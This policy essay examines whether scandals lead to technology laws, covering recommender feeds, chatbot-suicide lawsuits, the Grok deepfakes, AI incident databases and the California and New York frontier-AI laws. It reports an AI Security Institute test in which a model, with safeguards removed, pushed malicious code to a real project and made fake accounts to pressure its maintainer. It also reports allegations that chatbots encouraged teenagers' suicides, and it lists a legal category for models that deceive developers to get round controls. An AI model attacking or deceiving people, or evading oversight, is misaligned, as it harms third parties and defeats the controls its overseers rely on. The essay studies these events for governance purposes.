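KOSA is the strongest counterexample to the idea that child victims lead to laws. Bereaved parents and nearly the whole Senate supported it, but Congress did not enact it. Laws have also passed without child victims, including Australia's law on violent videos. Still, bills about protecting children seem to get further. None of the American bills aimed at radicalization reached a vote in either chamber, whereas the House and Senate have each passed one children's bill, but not the same one.

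The Ethiopian case, which had internal warnings, a named victim and a son willing to go to court, is evidence against the theory that a company's own documents lead to laws. Legislatures have also acted without such documents. Australia's age limit owed more to a bestselling book than to leaked research. Unlike the lawyers who sued Meta, legislators do not have to prove what a company knew, so a leak may influence them mainly through news coverage.

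KOSA is again the biggest problem for the claim that a ready bill is what counts. It had 69 co-sponsors by December 2025, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's office in *Blackburn Calls on Congress to Pass Senate Version of KOSA* (2025). The jury verdicts of March 2026 and the states' trial that August then brought the kind of publicity that should open a policy window, but Congress still did not pass it. Australia wrote a law from scratch in the 20 days after Christchurch. A draft therefore helps when the people who control the legislative timetable want to use it.

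Severity did not predict legislation in the cases of Myanmar and Ethiopia, but it might still do so when the harm is close to home. Christchurch offers some support for this, because New Zealand and Australia both passed laws after the attack. India is evidence against it. The victims there were citizens of a democracy and the company depended on its Indian users, yet the main official response was a rule for tracing messages. Many of the dead were poor, or strangers in the place where they died, so living under a government that can act may matter less than having influence over it.

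### Which expectation survives

Harms caused laws in a few narrow cases. The clearest is Australia's violent-video law, and others are single provisions, such as the British rule on coroners' access to a dead child's data. In each case the remedy was simple and closely matched a harm that everyone could recognise. Graver harms from recommenders did not bring more law, and neither did graver natural disasters.

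Harms sometimes sped up laws already in progress, as in Brazil, or changed them, as the Facebook Files probably did with the DSA. But harms don't reliably lead to legislation, since KOSA did not pass despite a long series of scandals.

The third expectation, that politics produces the law and the harm supplies an argument, explains the most about whether a law passes at all. It fits China's rules, the TikTok law, the spread of age limits and the different results in the four capitals. But "politics" can explain any outcome after the fact. A stricter version is that a broad law on recommenders passes only where someone who controls the legislative agenda has already decided to have one. Nothing in the record clearly contradicts this, since the Australian law of 2019 was narrow and did not concern recommenders. The EU KIDS Act will test it, because the Commission proposed the act and can keep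 it moving. If the stricter version is right, the act should become law without a new scandal, though perhaps with a weaker ban on profiling minors.

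## What early AI incidents show about frontier AI

ChatGPT brought generative AI to a mass public in November 2022, when most of the recommender controversies were already years old. The American politicians who dealt with generative AI's first scandals had long been arguing about Facebook and YouTube. Their record suggested that they would act fairly quickly on narrow, identifiable harms to children and leave product design mostly alone. They have largely followed that pattern with chatbots and image generators. Two states departed from it by regulating frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, without waiting for a disaster.

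### Chatbots and suicide

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, took his own life in February 2024 after forming an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service whose bots play fictional companions. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

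The Raine and Garcia lawsuits rest on better evidence than most complaints about feeds. The chat logs show exactly what the child read, and because the company's own software wrote those words, Section 230 is a much weaker defence. The cause of each death is still in dispute. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged Raine more than 100 times to seek help. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's lawsuit, so no court has ruled on whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

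California acted within a year of Garcia's lawsuit. State senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 on 30 January 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), and Garcia testified for it at several hearings. In August, Padilla wrote to every member of the legislature about Raine. His office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law* records final votes that September of 59 to 1 in the Assembly and 33 to 3 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October.

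The law requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referrals to crisis services. Companies must keep sexual content away from minors and remind them that they are talking to a machine, and injured families can sue. The Decoder's *California passes first U.S. law regulating AI companion chatbots* (2025) attributes the law to the suicides. The evidence for this is stronger than for most such claims, because Padilla introduced the bill after Garcia sued, and its central duty closely matches her allegations. The bill was already close to passing when the Raine case came, so that case can at most have helped it pass.

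New York had enacted a short law on AI companions in May 2025, so "first-in-the-nation" is a generous description of California's law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* more carefully describes California's law as the first with protections tailored to minors.

Legislators also removed the part of SB 243 that most resembled a rule on recommenders. As introduced, the bill would have barred operators from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique for keeping people engaged. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a broader bill, AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them.

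Other states considered chatbot laws in 2026. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that New York's legislature voted unanimously in June to prohibit companion chatbots for under-18s, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. The headline was premature because the governor still had to sign the bill. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety and objected that many of them copy age checks and bans from social media laws instead of addressing documented harms. Ambrose works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank often sceptical of technology regulation.

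Companies are trying to influence the bills as well as oppose them. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, describes efforts to draft state rules that exempt some of the companies' main products. McQue also describes Cynthia Montoya, a Colorado mother whose daughter Juliana started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. As with social media, bereaved parents who live and vote in the states concerned are among those campaigning for these laws.

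### The federal chatbot bills

Garcia and Raine's father both testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and in October senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reports another bill, introduced in late July, that would forbid chatbots to encourage self-harm or have romantic exchanges with children.

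On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved two chatbot bills along with KOSA. The CHATBOT Act would require parental consent for a teenager's account, let parents oversee it, and make companies notify them if a child on a family account appears suicidal, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*. The Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and limit how long a chatbot may retain their conversations. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) notes that senators removed families' right to sue from this bill, though California's law includes one.

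The House was more partisan. Its children's safety package, which included rules for chatbots, left committee in March by 28 votes to 24, with every Democrat opposed, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. The full House passed it in June. Liu (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*, judged the Senate bills' prospects in the House uncertain. By early December 2026, Congress had enacted none of these measures.

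### Sexual deepfakes and Grok

Congress has passed one law in response to generative AI scandals. In October 2023 a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated AI-generated nude images of female classmates. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) traced the aftermath through press reports in *From Incidents to Insights*. Parents organised meetings and demanded action from the school. The police opened an investigation but never recovered an image, so the evidence was mostly what students and staff remembered seeing. Some of the girls and their families campaigned for legislation, as did a Texas teenager whose classmates had done the same to her.

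The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent, whether they are real or computer-generated. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Only two members of the House voted against the act. It probably fared better than KOSA largely because platforms can comply without changing their recommenders, and because recognising the harm doesn't require a theory of mental health.

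The Grok scandal was much larger. Around the start of 2026, X users found that the platform's chatbot would edit photographs of real women and children to undress them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within about two weeks. Britain's Ofcom opened an investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January, California's attorney general opened one two days later, and the European Commission opened a case under the DSA on 26 January. X first limited image editing to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from undressing real people.

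Regulators could act so fast in these cases because they were using powers that legislators had already given them. In early February, Britain also brought into force an offence of creating intimate images without consent, which Parliament had enacted in June 2025. On 13 January the US Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, but the House never passed a similar bill that the Senate had approved in 2024. In March the European Parliament and national governments each backed adding a ban on "nudifier" systems to amendments to the EU's AI Act that the Commission had proposed months earlier for other reasons.

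### The same clocks

The table gives lags in completed months, with plus signs for minimums, as for the recommender cases.

| Case | Clock starts at | First bill | Enactment | Application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots, California | Harm, February 2024 | 11 | 19 | 22 |
| | Documentation and publicity, October 2024 | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Companion chatbots, US federal | Harm, February 2024 | At most 20 | 33+ | 33+ |
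| | Documentation and publicity, October 2024 | At most 12 | 25+ | 25+ |
| Sexual deepfakes, US federal | Publicity, November 2023 | Already proposed | 18 | 30 |
| Grok images, Britain | Publicity, January 2026 | Already enacted | Already enacted | 1 |

California's 11 months look quick beside the 57 months Britain took after the publicity about Molly Russell, but SB 243 is a short law about one kind of product, and parts of it have yet to take effect. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) notes that the last requirements apply only from July 2027, 32 months after Garcia sued. The federal rows also show that Congress can be slow on one AI harm and reasonably quick on another in the same two years.

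### What the incident databases can show

Individual scandals are a biased sample, because people remember the ones that led to regulation. Several organisations now keep databases of AI incidents, which researchers could in principle use as others have used lists of floods and shootings. The largest studies so far draw on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of press reports about harms in which an AI system played a part.

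In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) borrow their method from epidemiologists, who also have to work with incomplete reports. They sort types of incident into phases, from rare to endemic, and try to distinguish a real rise in danger from an increase in reports caused by wider use of a technology or a surge in press coverage. Their main example is self-driving cars, for which the database holds 75 incidents between July 2014 and February 2025.

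Researchers tested whether 17 events changed the number of reported incidents: three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three launches. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after, and corrected for the number of tests, since 17 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 58% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁷). None of the 17 effects was statistically significant. Incidents increased after four of the eight events that the researchers had expected to reduce them.

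Abraham and colleagues consider this result informative, and suggest that companies reacted so quickly that the shock and the response fell within the same six-month window. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days of the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A simpler explanation is that the data are too sparse. The database averages about 3.5 self-driving incidents per six months, so an uncorrected test would detect even a doubling only about one time in five. Press reports are also a poor measure of collisions. Their monthly correlation with the crashes that companies must report to California's motor vehicle department was only 0.12. When Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions fell almost to zero, but reported incidents rose because journalists were writing about the company.

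The contrast between self-driving cars and deepfakes is more useful than the tests. Reported deepfake incidents, adjusted for media attention and the spread of the tools, rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months. Abraham and colleagues attribute the difference to who controls the technology. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, so officials know whom to contact, whereas anonymous users had copied deepfake software thousands of times before any regulator took an interest. They found that an August 2020 TikTok policy significantly reduced deepfake risk, but later government frameworks did not. This result is somewhat uncertain because the database recorded only about one deepfake incident every five months in the early period.

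Richards and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In 962 incidents, they found that having an identifiable company to blame did not lead to more accountability. Incidents with no known developer or operator, four-fifths of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of the 48 incidents with a recorded response. But the two studies measure different things. Abraham and colleagues describe what companies can do when a regulator intervenes, while most of the responses that Richards and colleagues counted came from victims, parents and legislators. People may demand a law most strongly when there is no company they can complain to.

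Neither study measures whether incidents lead to laws. Measuring this would require a list of incidents that researchers had compiled without regard to whether legislation followed, and the dates of any later bills. The databases are a poor source for that list because their entries depend on English-language news coverage, which is also one of the things most likely to influence legislators.

### Frontier laws without a catastrophe

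California and New York have regulated the developers of frontier models although no such model had caused a catastrophe. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to test them for the ability to cause mass casualties or comparable damage, and to maintain a way to shut them down. The state could have sued developers who failed to take reasonable care. The legislature passed the bill in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a law based on model size could miss smaller, dangerous models and give the public false confidence.

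Newsom also asked a group of experts for advice, which they published the following June as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). They did not endorse any bill, but rejected the idea that governments should wait for observed harm. They argue that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive damage. They also reported that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

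Their historical cases are about what happens when governments act late:

- In 1988 a graduate student's program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5–10% of the computers on the internet within a day. Researchers had known of the weaknesses for years. The authorities prosecuted the student, but the weaknesses remained as the internet became commercial.
- Strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer appeared in the 1950s. The first federal rule, in 1966, was a single mild sentence on each packet, for which the companies themselves had lobbied. The big settlement with the states came only in 1998.
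- A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute predicted that carbon dioxide levels could rise by 25% by 2000. Oil companies continued to stress uncertainty in public after their own models had accurately forecast warming.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers should require companies to disclose what they know, protect whistleblowers and let outsiders check companies' claims. The recommendation is sensible, and the tobacco case closely resembles the Facebook Files. But the industries they chose all turned out to be dangerous. A fair comparison would include feared technologies that proved harmless, where early rules would have imposed burdens and achieved little. They also give brief examples of rules that worked, including seat belt requirements and building codes.

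Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which omits SB 1047's shutdown requirement and broad liability. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

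The two laws had committed sponsors, friendly majorities and, after the bills were weakened, a governor willing to sign. They had none of the features that accompanied social media legislation, such as child victims or bereaved families. This fits the expectation that laws result from politics, and that evidence of danger serves as an argument for them. It also shows that a law can pass without a prior harm. But these laws are modest, and they don't show whether a legislature would impose costly limits on developers without a disaster. SB 1047 is the closest thing to an answer so far.

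### What counts as an incident

SB 53 will produce a public record of frontier AI harms only if companies have to report the right events. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the legal definitions. California lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or injury;
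2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
4. a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days to report, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's final act uses the same definition of an incident. An earlier version of that act would have tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The EU's AI Act mostly covers harm that has already happened, with reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days depending on the type of harm.

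These definitions would probably have missed the best-documented frontier incident of 2026. That July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks.

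Because nobody was hurt and the model deceived a stranger, not its developer, the event fits none of California's four categories. It still seems more informative about loss of control than many injuries would be. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a definition that might have covered it. Before releasing a frontier model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model poses no unacceptable threat, and any later event that weakened a claim in it would be an incident. The company would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours, and the agency could require every developer to fix the weakness. Ortega models this on the rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also count near misses. The proposal covers publicly deployed systems, so it would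 have to be broadened to include government tests. The company would also write the claims that officials judge it by.

### What governments did in autumn 2026

Cyberattacks by people using AI agents rose within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). The attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and the centre thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, November 2026). Many of these breaches are thought to have involved AI, but such figures cannot show how many.

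Official responses by 5 December were mostly warnings and proposals:

- **Warnings.** The British centre published its assessment on 24 November. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns were targeting critical infrastructure around the world, according to Newsweek (December 2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*.
- **Executive action.** On 4 October President Trump announced a task force on AI, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence, as the Washington Examiner (October 2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*.
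- **Bills.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would outlaw superintelligent systems and pause advanced development, according to Reason (November 2026), in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.
- **Hearings.** The law firm WilmerHale (November 2026), in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expected hearings and subpoenas after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

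None of these steps is an enacted law, and not all of them were reactions to the incidents. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill before the institute published its analysis, and Sanders had been criticising the AI industry since long before that. Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations*.

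The absence of a law so far is weak evidence that none will follow, because fewer than six months have passed since the test. In the recommender record, only a few laws came that fast, such as Australia's after the Christchurch attack and Brazil's after Felca's video. The case involved no deaths and no campaigning families, which are features associated with inaction in that record. Its one unusual strength is that a government documented it, with full records of what the model did.

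### Would a warning shot bring strong rules?

Some people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous hope for a warning shot, an incident serious enough to reveal the larger danger without being a catastrophe itself. The hope has some historical support. Congress passed the new-drug rules of 1938 within nine months of the first reported deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide, and Australia legislated 20 days after the Christchurch attack. Laboratory accidents in the United States in the summer of 2014, including a possible exposure of government staff to live anthrax, killed nobody, but by October the White House had paused federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could make influenza and certain coronaviruses more dangerous.

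In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares argued against relying on an AI disaster to produce the difficult, well-aimed measures he thought necessary. Soares was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risk of losing control of AI. His main example was COVID-19. If any event should have led governments to restrict gain-of-function research, he argued, it was a pandemic that killed millions, but advocates had not managed to get even that research banned.

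There are two good replies. First, scientists still dispute whether the pandemic had anything to do with a laboratory, so it was a poor warning about laboratory research in particular. An AI system that attacked a power grid and left logs would be easier to interpret. Second, the United States did eventually act. In May 2025, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for such research in some countries and a pause on the most dangerous kinds at home.

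But the order supports Soares's argument as much as his critics'. It came more than five years after the pandemic began, it is not a statute, and a later president can revoke it. The government also lifted the 2014 pause after three years. The response to the Morris worm was similar. The Pentagon's research agency set up a computer emergency response team within weeks, which was a real achievement, but nobody required the network itself to become more secure.

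The recommender record suggests that the likeliest result of a warning shot is a quick, narrow law about the harm people saw. Legislators responded to the Christchurch attack with a rule about violent videos, and to the first chatbot suicides with a suicide protocol. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, legislators would probably address criminal misuse first, and might not consider whether the next model could act on its own. The existing proposals are therefore important, because a legislature looking for a response in 2027 could adapt SB 53, an incident regime like Ortega's, or the Sanders–Casar ban, with very different results.

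### Where the analogy is weakest

Speed is the most obvious difference. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimates that the length of software task a model can complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months (November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). The EU signed the DSA 13 months after the first Facebook Files article. At METR's rate, a lag of that length spans

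13 / 3.6 ≈ 3.6 doublings,

or roughly a twelvefold increase. The best public models now manage tasks that take a skilled person about 27 hours, so by the time such a law passed they would manage about 330 hours, or eight weeks of full-time work. The trend may not continue, and longer tasks do not translate directly into greater danger. But Instagram's feed was still recognisably the same product 13 months after the leak, and a law written in response to an AI model may have to govern quite different ones. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that legal thresholds be easy to revise for this reason. General duties, such as reporting incidents, should age better than rules about particular capabilities.

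Many frontier harms would also lack a victim who could trace them to an AI company. Megan Garcia could show a judge what the chatbot had written to her son, but a patient whose hospital lost its records in a cyberattack may never learn whether the attackers used AI, let alone which company's. Without plaintiffs like Garcia, there would be no lawsuits like those that did so much to regulate Meta, and no parents attending hearings. If the harm were catastrophic, a law that followed the harm and the scandal might come too late to be of any use.

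Frontier AI is easier to regulate because only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models. In this respect it resembles self-driving cars more than deepfakes. This advantage lasts only while the companies keep control of the models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the right computers can run the model and nobody can recall it, which is roughly what happened with deepfake software.

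National security concerns could either speed up or slow down AI regulation. Congress passed the TikTok law in seven weeks when its members saw a recommender as a Chinese threat, and a cyberattack on American infrastructure might produce the same urgency. But the US government also wants powerful AI for itself and fears that China will build it first. In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters (November 2026) reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Social media companies could not use national security to argue against regulation in this way, because no government needed Instagram's feed for its defense.
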